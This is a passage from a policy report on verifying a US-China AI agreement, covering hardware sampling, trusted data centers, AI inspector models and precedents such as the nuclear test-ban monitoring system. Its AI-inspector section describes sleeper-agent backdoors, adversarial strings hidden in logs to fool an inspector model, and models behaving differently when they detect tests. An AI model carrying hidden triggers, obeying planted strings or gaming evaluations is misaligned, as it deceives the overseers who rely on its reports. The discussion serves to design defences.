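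Tests alone cannot show that a device meets the last requirement, because a hidden transmitter might stay silent until it received a particular signal. Hosts will therefore also want design rules, such as a ban on radio parts and on memory that keeps data when the power is off. The parties can write these rules in advance if the rules apply to any device, whatever method it uses.

The requirements should also describe the conditions of use, because Britain and Norway had trouble with generic equipment. For a network tap, these would include the speed of the cables, the space in the rack and who may enter the room. Governments can collect most of this information from existing data centers now, but will have to revise it as the buildings change.

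Finally, the parties need to agree on how to measure each requirement. The Open Skies Treaty set a resolution limit from the beginning, but its members still spent years deciding how to apply the rules to digital cameras. An AI agreement that specified only the required performance would leave the same kind of work for later.

### How many devices to take apart

Suppose a factory makes 50 network taps to an agreed design, and the host secretly alters 5 of them while certifying the batch. The inspecting party picks 10 at random and takes them apart. There are C(50,10) ways to choose 10 taps from 50, and C(45,10) of those choices contain only unaltered taps. The chance of finding at least one altered tap is therefore 1 − C(45,10)/C(50,10), or 69 percent.

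| Taps dismantled, out of 50 | Chance of finding an alteration if 5 are altered | Chance if 1 is altered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 20% |
| 20 | 93% | 40% |

Sampling is good at detecting widespread tampering but poor at finding a single altered device. The inspecting party would have to dismantle 48 of the 50 taps to have a 95 percent chance of finding one that had been altered. Dismantled taps also can't be used under the agreement, because the host can't be sure what the inspecting party did to them. A batch therefore needs at least 60 taps to supply 40 for use and 20 for examination.

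These figures assume that examiners recognise every altered tap they examine. If they miss half of them, the chance that examining 10 taps catches a host that altered 5 falls from 69 to 42 percent. Changes inside a chip would be especially easy to miss. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its intended design as an unsolved research problem.

The inspecting party can add some protection by assigning taps to sites by lot. If the host needs an altered tap at one particular data center, a single altered tap has a 2 percent chance of ending up there. With 5 altered taps, there is about a 4 percent chance that one reaches that site and that all 10 taps the inspecting party dismantles are clean.

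But the host may be able to wait and see where the altered tap goes, then run its forbidden training at that site. To make this harder, inspectors could swap taps between sites at random times. A training run that lasted several months would then probably still be going when the altered tap was moved. Each swap breaks seals and interrupts monitoring, however, so inspectors couldn't do it every week.

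Sampling also finds only differences from the design. If the design has a weakness, all 50 taps will have it and still match the drawings. Joint design and hostile testing have to catch such weaknesses.

### A network tap and a trusted data center

A network tap fits the procedure well because it does one job, engineers can make many identical copies, and publicly available models can supply the test data. The host can watch the tap's outgoing line itself. The inspecting party has more to worry about after the tap leaves the laboratory, because a host could run a second cable around a genuine device. Approval should therefore include a map of every cable at the site, and inspectors should compare the map with the building before sealing the tap.

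Each government brings secrets to a mutually trusted data center, so each needs both certification and authentication. Both should be able to inspect the computers and the software that runs the tests, in line with a best practice that Harack and colleagues call "Transparent infrastructure; secret test content".

Dismantling a sample gives less protection at this scale. If 10 of the center's 1,000 servers had been altered, examining 100 would give about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one had been altered, the chance would be 10 percent, and one might be enough to copy a secret model. Approval should therefore focus on the ways information could leave. If the building had a single outgoing line that could carry only a verdict, and guards from both sides searched everything that left, an altered server could still read the model, but getting the model out would be very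 difficult.

An altered server could still falsify a test's result. The parties could reduce that risk by running each test on computers from two unrelated suppliers and comparing the results. Replacement parts should come from sealed spares that were already in the building when the parties approved it. Otherwise, a server failure could let one side bring in an altered replacement. Engineers have yet to build even a small cluster that rivals can secure together, so the first approval should cover a few racks rather than a whole building.

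Withdrawing approval from the center would stop every check that depended on it. Hosts should therefore keep their original records until the center reopens, and the agreement should specify whether they may continue training in the meantime.

### An AI model as inspector

An AI model that audits a host's records is a file of numbers, so both governments can use a hash to confirm that every copy is identical. They therefore do not need to sample copies. However, any hidden flaw is in every copy, and examiners cannot take a model apart and compare it with a drawing.

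**Provenance.** China would suspect a model from an American company, and the United States would suspect a Chinese one even if anyone could download it, because access to the file does not reveal everything its developers trained it to do. The parties could ask for a complete record of the training data and code, and rerun randomly chosen parts of the training at a facility they both trusted. Few commercial developers would disclose that much, so the governments might need a model trained for this purpose. Or each side could supply its own model, and human inspectors could examine any case where the models disagreed. The two models might still make the same mistakes, since developers often train on much of the same public text.

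**Hidden behavior.** Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Training the models on examples that provoked the bad behavior sometimes taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely, which hid the problem. Testers would be unlikely to find such a trigger by chance, because even three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form 125 trillion sequences.

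The host could also attack an honest model, because the host writes the records that the model reads. Wallin and Reddie describe how users have bypassed language models' safeguards by adding strings of text that often look like gibberish. A host could hide such a string in a log file. The attack team should therefore be allowed to put anything into the test records.

A host would want a copy of the model to practise on if it hoped to fool it reliably. It has a good reason to ask for one, since it needs to certify that the model will not leak its secrets, but giving it that access would weaken the inspection. The parties could let the host examine the model only inside a trusted facility, with a limit on the number of trials. They could also approve five models and let the inspecting party choose one at random on the day of the inspection. The host would then need an attack that worked on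 all five, although attacks on one language model often work on others.

The model also needs an information barrier, because a written explanation could contain a company's secrets. The inspecting party should receive only answers from a fixed list, and the agreement should settle the questions in advance. Even yes-or-no answers can leak secrets, since 256 of them are enough to reveal a 256-bit encryption key. Withholding the explanation makes the model's errors hard to explain, as happened with the plutonium detectors, so a few cleared reviewers from both sides may need to read it in full inside the facility.

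**Recognising tests.** A model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave differently in real inspections. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could distinguish tests from ordinary use in 1,000 transcripts and prompts. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Models have become much more capable since then, so the parties should assume that an AI inspector can recognise many of its tests.

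If a model catches all 299 violations in a test, testers can normally be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent. That confidence is unwarranted if the model performs better during tests than in ordinary use. A neutral laboratory could instead place invented violations among real records during ordinary inspections, with the host's consent. If the model caught 99 percent of violations in announced tests but only 80 percent of the planted ones, the panel would have grounds to withdraw it. The planted violations would have to look completely real, which is difficult because the model may detect small inconsistencies that people overlook.

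**Updates.** Retraining can change a model's behavior in unintended ways, so the panel should treat each retrained version as a new device and repeat the full set of tests. It should also repeat the relevant tests after changes to the model's instructions or the software around it. The parties will need to update the model from time to time, because hosts would gradually learn the weaknesses of one that never changed. After an update, the parties could run the old and new versions side by side for several months and investigate the cases where the two gave different results.

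No existing test can rule out hidden behavior in a large model. The panel should therefore approve AI inspectors at first only for work that people or other tools can check, such as flagging suspicious records for human inspectors. A warning from the model could justify a closer look, but a data center should not be cleared solely because the model found no problems.

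## Setting up and running the standing body

A standing body is a permanent organisation or commission that prepares, operates or updates an agreement. It employs the people who test the devices, install them and answer the incident line. The best precedent for founding such a body early is the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Scientists began designing the system in 1976, twenty years before governments adopted the treaty. It has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, although the treaty has never entered into force.

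### Twenty years of seismology

Governments first asked experts how to monitor a nuclear test ban in July 1958, at a meeting in Geneva. Britain proposed a network of 160 to 170 seismic posts, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025). The network, which was never built, could have identified 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have had to investigate the rest. The Soviet Union expected about 20 such cases a year and the United States about 100.

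Experts kept meeting occasionally until 1973, when two young Swedish defense researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that such meetings would never produce a system. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate and a consistent agenda. The disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts, on 22 July 1976. Americans and Soviets took part, and a Chinese scientist had joined by 1986.

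By 1978 the group had designed a system with more than 50 seismic stations, a way to exchange data, and international centers to process the data. Each station would routinely report a few numbers about every signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and send the full recording only on request. Routine reports had to be short because telex lines carried just 80 bits a second. The group then ran three large tests of the system. Dahlman (2013) writes in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear* that the treaty's network still follows this basic design.

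| Test | Stations | Data centers | Main advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75, in 37 countries | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | Worldwide exchange of short reports |
| 1991 | A similar number | The same three, plus Canberra | Full digital recordings; direct links between centers |
| 1995–2000 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary; 60 countries took part | One, near Washington | Continuous operation of a prototype for the treaty |

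Because most of the signals came from earthquakes, governments could take part without revealing anything about their weapons. Moscow and Washington each had a center in the first two tests, so neither government had to rely on the other's analysis.

Treaty negotiations began in early 1994 under a mandate to take the group's work into account, according to the Acronym Institute. The timetable depended on politics. The chairman hoped to finish by spring 1995, but China wanted to continue testing and France wanted to keep the option of testing open until its presidential election that May, according to the same source. The UN adopted the treaty in September 1996. The experts' work probably made the treaty quicker to write, but 18 years had passed before negotiators used it.

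### The Preparatory Commission

The treaty's signatories founded a Preparatory Commission on 19 November 1996, and its secretariat started work in Vienna four months later. The commission's job is to get the verification system ready and persuade more states to ratify. It has two working groups, one for administration and one for verification, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of Norway's seismological institute by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna.

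The prototype center near Washington stayed open until 2000 while the commission built its replacement in Vienna. The prototype handed over its software in stages, and many of its analysts went on to support the new center. This overlap helped, but building the station network was still slow. The commission certified its first station in 2000, and ten years after the signing the network was only about 60 percent complete.

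CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 of the 321 planned stations and 14 of the 16 laboratories as certified at the end of 2025. Work had not started on 13 stations. The commission, which uses the initials of the organisation it is preparing, has 325 staff, two-thirds of them in verification, and an annual budget of $139.3 million, or about $413,000 for each planned station and laboratory.

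Running the network has become harder as it ages. The commission has put off replacing major equipment and now has to agree with its members on how to pay for it. By the end of 2025, members had paid only 84 percent of the dollar part of their dues for the year, down from 95 percent a year earlier. Of the 89 countries that host stations or laboratories, 42 have an agreement in force that covers matters such as customs and taxes, and spare parts are more likely to be held up at the border in the other 47.

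The network proved useful long before it was finished. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, was small, but 22 of the 99 seismic stations then operating recorded it, according to the Arms Control Association. Two weeks later, a station in Yellowknife, Canada, 7,500 kilometers away, detected traces of radioactive xenon, which confirmed that the explosion was nuclear. According to CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, more than 60 seismic stations recorded the 2009 test, 94 recorded the 2013 test, and over 100 facilities registered the largest test, in 2017. Detection improved partly because the explosions were larger.

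Proving that an explosion was nuclear is harder than detecting it. The network took about 55 days to detect radioactive xenon after North Korea's 2013 test, and it found none after the 2009 test. By one estimate, North Korea contained more than 99.9 percent of the radioactive material from the 2009 test. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s 2009 Nuclear Test* also raises the possibility that the event was a conventional explosion made to look like a nuclear one.

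### What the treaty cannot do yet

An inspection of the site might have settled the question, but the commission has no right to carry one out until the treaty enters into force. The treaty's 51-member Executive Council, described in Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026), does not exist yet either. For now, inspectors can only practise, and the commission chose Namibia to host a full-scale exercise in 2026, the first since 2014.

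The same gap affects disputes between the major powers. At the end of 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of testing nuclear weapons. The commission's head, Robert Floyd, defended the network's ability to detect tests, according to European Interest's *Nuclear weapons monitor warns over risk of escalation*, but he could not offer to send a team to investigate.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) needs ratification by 44 named states to enter into force, and nine have not ratified: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Requiring every state on a long list to ratify is risky even when most are willing. If each of 44 states had an independent 98 percent chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 doing so would be 0.98⁴⁴, or about 41 percent. Members could apply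 the treaty provisionally, an option that the International Group on Global Security's *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* considers, but inspectors would still need access to the states that matter most.

### Why the experts could start without a treaty

The test-ban work needed three levels of consent, and each level let states do more.

| Work | Consent it needed | Started |
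|---|---|---|
| Design, data formats and trials with earthquakes | Permission for scientists to take part, with no promise to negotiate | 1976 |
| Permanent staff, budget and stations | Signature of the treaty, and approval from each host country | 1996 |
| On-site inspections and the Executive Council | Ratification by all 44 named states | Not yet |

Governments accepted the technical work because it did not commit them to anything. According to Dahlman, nobody saw it as a substitute for negotiations or as a promise to begin them. The work also served other purposes. Earthquake researchers could use the data, and the United States had been paying for a large group of seismometers in Norway since 1968 because the geology there was good for recording Soviet tests.

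The group's official status as part of the disarmament conference also made governments more willing to send experts and pay for stations. Chairs usually rotate in international organisations, but the group had only two in 20 years, which kept its work consistent.

For political reasons, governments restricted the experts to seismology. Methods for detecting xenon, which later provided the proof that an explosion was nuclear, were still at an early stage during the treaty negotiations. The mandate of an AI group should therefore cover every kind of verification tool, including ones that governments find awkward to discuss.

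States that would not accept a binding ban have let the commission build much of the system that would enforce one. China has never ratified the treaty, but the commission certified another monitoring station there in 2025. An AI agreement could work the same way, with signature authorising the staff, budget and trial equipment, and limits on training taking effect only after ratification.

### How far the precedent carries over to AI

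An AI group's equipment has to go inside the host's building, so the group would need political consent the first time it tried a device in a working data center, much earlier than the seismologists needed it.

Companies own most of those data centers, and their engineers know the hardware best, so a group without them would design equipment that does not fit. But each company would want its own data format to become the standard, and might use the meetings to learn about its competitors. Government and university engineers should therefore write the requirements and bring in companies to test them.

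Secrecy is a smaller problem at the start, because the body could test its equipment on public AI models running on public data, much as seismologists could test theirs on earthquakes. These tests would show whether the equipment works, but not whether it can withstand a host with something to hide.

The pace of change is harder to deal with. The seismologists took eight years to reach their first large test and nearly 19 to reach the third. Their design lasted, even as the links between stations improved from telex to satellite, because earthquakes and explosions did not change. An AI group should likewise focus on methods that can outlast a generation of chips, such as ways to sample records and interpret a failed check. Its equipment would still age. Dahlman warns that civilian science may overtake the systems a treaty defines, as has begun to happen in seismology.

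An AI group could run three tests on a much shorter schedule:

1. **Within six months.** Each side runs a public model on its own chips, records the work in a shared format and sends the other side hashes. Each inserts some false records for the other to find.
2. **Within a year.** Centers in the United States, China and a third country rerun the same samples and compare their verdicts.
3. **In the second year.** The equipment runs continuously on a few racks in working data centers in both countries.

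The first test needs little more than permission for engineers to exchange harmless data. The second may need export licences, and the third needs approval from both security services and at least two companies. If the third stalls, the first two will still have produced a common format and trained people.

James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that arms control suits AI at this stage. He told a Brookings event that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The lack of data is a reason to set up a technical group, since trials would supply some of it. Trials would do less to resolve the disagreement about risks, although the experts would at least learn where they disagree.

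### Design choices for an AI body

A permanent AI body would face the same choices as the test-ban commission, in most cases with less room to compromise.

| Choice | Option | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | United States and China | Quick to found; covers the leading developers | No mediator; other countries may ignore its findings |
| | Every willing state | Wider legitimacy and more experts | Slower; more governments learn sensitive methods |
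| Voting | Unanimous | No state has to accept a decision it opposes | One member can stop all work |
| | Majority | Work continues despite an objection | Meaningless with two members; a major power that loses may leave |
| Funding | Dues from governments | Keeps companies at a distance | Members pay late or withhold money to gain leverage |
| | Fee on large data centers | Income grows with the work | Needs legislation; gives companies influence |
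| Staff clearance | Staff on loan, cleared by their own governments | Each government trusts its own people | Staff may report to their intelligence services |
| | Permanent staff, cleared jointly | More independent; experience accumulates | Either government can reject a candidate |
| Data custody | Every member gets the data | Members can check the findings themselves | Exposes company and state secrets |
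| | Host keeps the data; the body keeps hashes | Protects secrets | The host can lose or destroy the originals |
| Location | One neutral country | Neither power controls the building | Far from the data centers; a target for spies |
| | Offices in both countries | Close to the equipment; allows parallel analysis | Higher cost; either government can close an office |
| Exercises | The body can order them | Finds faults and keeps staff in practice | Interrupts business; a possible cover for spying |
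| | Only at a host's invitation | Easier for governments to accept | Years may pass between exercises |

The body could begin work once the United States and China have both joined, and admit other states later. A chair from a third country would provide a mediator from the start. Requiring every country with a large AI industry to join first would repeat the test-ban treaty's mistake.

The voting rule should depend on the subject. The director could order tests and hire staff without a vote, the budget could require both powers' approval, and an inspection could go ahead unless both powers rejected it. This would protect routine work from political quarrels. Neither power is likely to accept the inspection rule until trials have shown what inspectors would see.

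Late payment hurts a body with few members more than one with many. The test-ban commission kept working in 2025 with about a sixth of its dues unpaid, but a two-member body would lose half its income if one member stopped paying. The members could deposit two years' budget in advance, about $279 million at the commission's level of spending. That would give the staff time to finish current work and continue monitoring during a dispute.

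To address security clearance, staff on loan from governments could do sensitive work in pairs, with one person from each side. This makes it harder for either person to alter a result or copy a secret unnoticed, but it doubles the payroll. A government could also stop the work by recalling its staff, so the body would need some permanent staff to keep the devices running.

Who holds the data affects who judges a violation. The test-ban secretariat collects and analyses data, but member states decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion. Ringdal and colleagues contrast this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, where the secretariat makes assessments. Because states decide, the test-ban secretariat does not have to accuse a member, but each state needs its own analysts. Norway's government relies on its seismological institute, NORSAR, for details that the secretariat has no mandate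 to provide.

An AI body could not share the underlying data with every member, so governments would have to rely more on its conclusions. It could report that a record matched, did not match or was missing, and let governments decide whether someone had broken the rules. The host should deposit an encrypted copy of its records in a third country, with the key split between the host and the body, so that the host could not destroy the evidence.

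The early seismic tests suggest that the body could have a center in each country to analyse the same samples, and a third in a neutral country to investigate disagreements. This would cost more than a single headquarters, but the work could continue if one government closed its center.

The right to run exercises is easy to grant at the beginning and hard to add later. The test-ban inspectors went 12 years between full-scale exercises, which would be far too long for AI because several generations of equipment would pass in that time. The founding text could allow four exercises a year with invented data, including one at short notice. Each message should carry a code that duty officers can recognize as marking a drill, so that nobody mistakes it for an attack.

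### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Three existing bodies could take on some of this work. The newest, a dialogue on AI between the United States and China, has the right members. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries had established the dialogue and that Washington had proposed a notification system for incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Both governments confirmed the dialogue and a channel for incidents after President Xi's state visit later that week.

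The dialogue has a narrow mandate, which is to exchange "views on risks and benefits", according to both official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese statement calls the subject AI, while the American one uses "SI", for super intelligence. The difference is harmless in itself, but the channel's operators will need a shared vocabulary.

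Bessent said on 10 November that the U.S.-China talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the talks had not yet taken place. Public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

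The results of the November exchange itself are not publicly clear. The main reported result that month was an agreement between the two presidents, who met in Shenzhen, that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. No available tool could verify compliance with such a promise.

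Earlier hotlines give some reason for caution, since American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, incident classes and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, noted that companies have no role in the plan. They would usually be the first to know about an incident, so any report they must file with their own government should also go to the channel's duty officers.

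The dialogue would also need engineers, a budget, a laboratory and permission to exchange technical data to operate a verification tool. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hopes to turn it into a "structured ongoing dialogue", and suggests technical exchanges on testing models and on building sandboxes that can contain them. His suggestion is close to what Israelsson and Dahlman concluded in 1973. At the same event, Kyle Chan of Brookings said an official dialogue is valuable because it shows that China's leaders approve. The seismologists benefited from similar backing.

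### The institute network and the UN panel

Government AI institutes have more of the necessary technical skill. The United States, Britain, seven other countries and the European Union launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024, and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members share research and run joint tests of AI models and agents, partly to learn why laboratories get different results. Agreeing on how to test would help prepare for an approval panel. But China is not among the founders, and the network has no power to enter a data center or order a company to hand over records.

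The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the widest membership. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Each year they summarize the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without telling governments what to do. The panel covers only non-military uses. The United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026, so the panel is unlikely to become responsible for equipment inside American data centers.

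| Body | Mandate | What it would need before operating a verification tool |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and channel | Exchange views; communicate about incidents | Technical staff, a budget, a laboratory, legal access to sites, a role for companies |
| Institute network | Share research and improve testing | China's participation, a treaty or contract that grants access, secure shared facilities |
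| UN scientific panel | Summarise evidence every year | A new operational mandate, permanent technical staff, American support |

The dialogue is the best place to start, because a government would have to reverse its position before either of the other two bodies could be used. Washington and Beijing could create a technical group under the dialogue with a five-year mandate, two permanent co-chairs and a written statement that taking part commits nobody to negotiate. American and Chinese institutes could lend the engineers, and the UN panel could publish the group's unclassified findings for other countries.

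Choosing the Chinese members would be awkward. On 8 September, twelve days before Bessent announced the dialogue, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. China called the accusation groundless. Engineers from those firms are among the best qualified to join, but Washington would probably refuse to work with them. The group could begin with university researchers and admit company engineers when it needed the firms' data centers for the third test.

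## What happened when standby arrangements were called on

A body with engineers, money and a mandate could still fail when governments need it, and earlier standby arrangements have had very different results. In 2013, inspectors were at work in Syria 22 days after the country joined the chemical weapons treaty. The European Union has kept rapid-response troops on standby since 2007 but has never deployed them.

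| Case | What was ready | What was missing | Time from demand to action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons inspectors in Syria, 2013 | A treaty, trained inspectors, working agreements with the UN | A plan for destroying the chemicals; knowledge of undeclared sites | 22 days from accession to the first verification visit | Syria gave up what it had declared and kept other weapons hidden |
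| Kigali Amendment, 2016 | Draft texts, a parent treaty, a fund | Agreement on dates and money | Seven years from the first proposals; 11 months from the decision to finish | Adopted in 2016, in force since 2019 |
| UN Article 43 forces, from 1945 | A treaty duty to supply troops | Agreement on how many, from whom and based where | No action | Governments formed coalitions instead |
| EU Battlegroups, from 2007 | Trained troops on a six-month rota | Shared funding; a common will to use them | No deployment | Governments sent other forces or none |

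### Inspectors in Syria within 22 days

On 21 August 2013, a chemical attack killed many civilians in Ghouta, a suburban area of Damascus. Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons to avoid airstrikes by the United States and its allies, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). On 14 September, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 7 October 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013). Syria applied the convention provisionally until it became binding a month later.

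On 27 September, the convention's Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the UN Security Council set the deadlines. A team of 19 OPCW and 16 UN staff reached Damascus four days later. On 6 October, the inspectors watched Syrian workers use cutting torches and angle grinders to destroy missile warheads, bombs and mixing equipment. By 17 October, the team had inspected 11 sites, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission. Political decisions took 13 of the 22 days between Syria's accession and the first visit, and the inspectors needed the other nine.

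The inspectors could move quickly because the OPCW had been doing this work since 1997. It had signed a cooperation agreement with the UN in 2001 and another on security in 2011, so the two organisations did not have to negotiate who would protect the team. Ban paid for the UN's first activities with $2 million from an existing allowance for unforeseen spending. A support base in Cyprus, two trust funds and an agreement on the mission's legal status were still plans when he wrote.

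Nobody had a workable plan for destroying about 1,000 tonnes of Syria's chemicals during a war. Neither the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons nor the UN had a mandate to do it, and UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon warned that such an operation had never been tried before. Other governments solved the problem by shipping the chemicals out of Syria. Early in 2013, before Syria had agreed to give up its chemical weapons, American engineers had started building a transportable machine to neutralise such chemicals, and the United States installed two of the machines on a ship. This is a rare case of a tool that was ready when governments needed it.

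All the chemicals that Syria declared and handed over in 2014 and all 27 of its declared production facilities have been destroyed, but the OPCW could certify only what Syria had declared. Syria submitted its formal declaration on 24 October 2013, according to B2's *First step in Syria's plan to dismantle chemical weapons* (2013). By 2016, the OPCW's head was complaining that many of Syria's answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible" (Al-Bab, 2025). Syria had amended the declaration 20 times by October 2024, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR).

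The full extent of the concealment began to emerge after the Assad government fell in December 2024. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been involved. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. In August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, its director-general said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Inspections took three weeks to start, but more than 12 years later the OPCW still could not confirm that Syria's declaration was accurate and complete.

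An AI agreement would lack the pressure that made Syria cooperate. The United States and Russia forced a much weaker state to accept inspectors, whereas the United States and China would have to admit inspectors themselves. A trained model could also be easier to hide than chemical weapons, since it fits on a few storage drives. The recent discoveries in Syria depended partly on interviews with former weapons experts and thousands of pages of documents that the new authorities handed over. The parties to an AI agreement cannot count on a change of government to produce such evidence, which strengthens the case for protecting whistleblowers from the start.

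### The Kigali Amendment and its ready draft

The 2016 Kigali Amendment added hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, to the Montreal Protocol. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that an existing American-led draft sped up the agreement.

The history only weakly supports this claim. Micronesia, Mauritius and Morocco first proposed an HFC amendment in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon submitted their own, according to IGSD (2016), an environmental policy institute. The 54-country African group gave its support in 2015. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, says detailed negotiations took seven years. By the end there were four competing proposals, so governments did not have one agreed text ready to adopt.

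At a meeting in Dubai in November 2015, the parties decided to aim for an amendment the following year. They did not set up a group to write the legal text until a one-day meeting immediately before the final conference, according to IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations. The talks "went to the brink and back", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, and delegates negotiated all night before finishing early on a Saturday morning.

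Dates and money caused most of the difficulty. Under the final deal, rich countries began cutting HFCs in 2019, most developing countries had to stop increasing their use in 2024, and a smaller group that includes India and several Gulf states has until 2028. Rich countries also agreed to help pay for the change. A draft can leave blanks for such terms, but countries still have to negotiate them.

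The existing drafts may well have shortened the 11 months between Dubai and Kigali. The Protocol's fund and technical panels probably helped at least as much, because developing countries were already used to receiving money through them. Estimating how many months the drafts saved would require a similar negotiation without drafts for comparison, and Wilkinson and colleagues support the claim that they saved time only by citing a general UNEP page about the Protocol. HFCs were also a slow-moving problem, so the case is weak evidence of how fast governments could adopt a draft in a crisis.

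An AI agreement drafted in advance could likewise save time once the United States and China wanted one, but they would still have to negotiate what China receives in return for accepting inspections.

### Forces that the United Nations never received

In Article 43 of the UN Charter, signed in 1945, member states promised to make troops available to the Security Council. Governments were to negotiate the details in special agreements "as soon as possible". Military officers from the five permanent members of the Council started work on the general principles in 1946. By April 1947 they had agreed on 25 of 41 draft articles.

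The remaining articles covered what each power would give. The Soviet Union wanted all five to supply equal forces of the same kinds. The United States and others wanted contributions of comparable value, which would have let the Americans provide more ships and aircraft. The officers also disagreed about where the forces would be based and how soon they would go home after an operation. The talks broke down in 1948, and no government has ever signed a special agreement.

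When North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, the Security Council recommended within two days that members help the South. It could do so because the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council's meetings and could not veto the recommendation. The United States then led a coalition of countries that volunteered forces. Even if the Article 43 forces had existed, the Soviet Union could have vetoed their use by attending.

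The UN later tried a weaker arrangement, in which governments listed troops they might provide but could still refuse any particular mission. Nineteen governments had made such pledges by May 1994. That month the Council voted to send a larger force to Rwanda, where a genocide was under way, and none of the 19 agreed to contribute. Most of the reinforcements arrived after the genocide had ended.

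Both failures are relevant to an AI agreement that leaves members' contributions to be decided later. For example, a treaty might oblige members to "make inspectors and secure facilities available". Unless an annex specifies how many inspectors each government must provide, which agencies they will come from and who will pay for them, a government can keep its promise indefinitely without supplying anyone.

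### Why the EU has never sent a Battlegroup

The EU Battlegroups avoided the main fault of Article 43 because their troops exist. Each has about 1,500 soldiers, and the EU planned to keep two on standby at a time, with countries taking six-month turns. Since January 2007, the EU has aimed to have a Battlegroup on the ground within ten days of deciding to launch a mission. The troops can stay for 30 days, or up to 120 if resupplied.

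Late in 2008, the UN asked the EU for a force to protect civilians in eastern Congo until more peacekeepers arrived. Britain and Germany led the two Battlegroups on standby, and neither government wanted to send its own. In January 2014, EU ministers approved a mission to the Central African Republic but asked for volunteers instead of using a Battlegroup. The mission started on 1 April, about ten weeks later.

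EU countries that send troops pay most of the cost themselves, and a common fund has covered only about a tenth of it. The countries on standby when a crisis occurs therefore bear most of the cost of an operation that benefits every member. Suppose an operation costs €100 million and is worth €150 million to the EU as a whole. The lead country supplies 60 percent of the troops, receives a fifth of the benefit and pays a fifth of the common fund. If the fund covers 10 percent of the cost, the lead country pays €56 million for a benefit of €30 million, so it refuses, even though the EU as a whole would gain €50 million. The fund would have to cover 75 percent of the cost for the lead country to break even.

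Every EU member state can veto a mission in the Council, although one that is only unenthusiastic can abstain. The countries supplying the troops also have to agree, and some need a vote in their own parliament. The ten-day target covers none of this, because the ten days are counted only from the EU's decision.

A Battlegroup suits a small, urgent operation that someone else will soon take over, but many real requests were for a larger force, a longer stay or specialists such as military trainers. The EU has since tried to correct this mismatch with a Rapid Deployment Capacity of up to 5,000 troops, which planners can assemble from different units to suit the task.

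An AI agreement between two states would have fewer vetoes, but its costs could be even more uneven. If both states switched off every large data center, the one with more chips would lose more income, and it would know this before voting. Agreeing beforehand on compensation for their companies could make refusal less tempting. Matching the standby arrangement to the mission would be harder than it is with soldiers, since the next AI incident may not resemble the last one.

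### Chatham House's three crises

Wilkinson and colleagues used published research and interviews with crisis experts to study what makes a crisis lead to lasting rules. They compared three crises that differed in their global impact and in how governments responded.

In the 2007–08 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to rescue banks. Governments came to coordinate mainly through the G20, and they turned an existing forum of regulators into the stronger Financial Stability Board. One reform works like a standing trigger, automatically subjecting a bank to closer supervision and higher capital requirements when its score for global importance passes a threshold. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, even though the crisis hurt them too.

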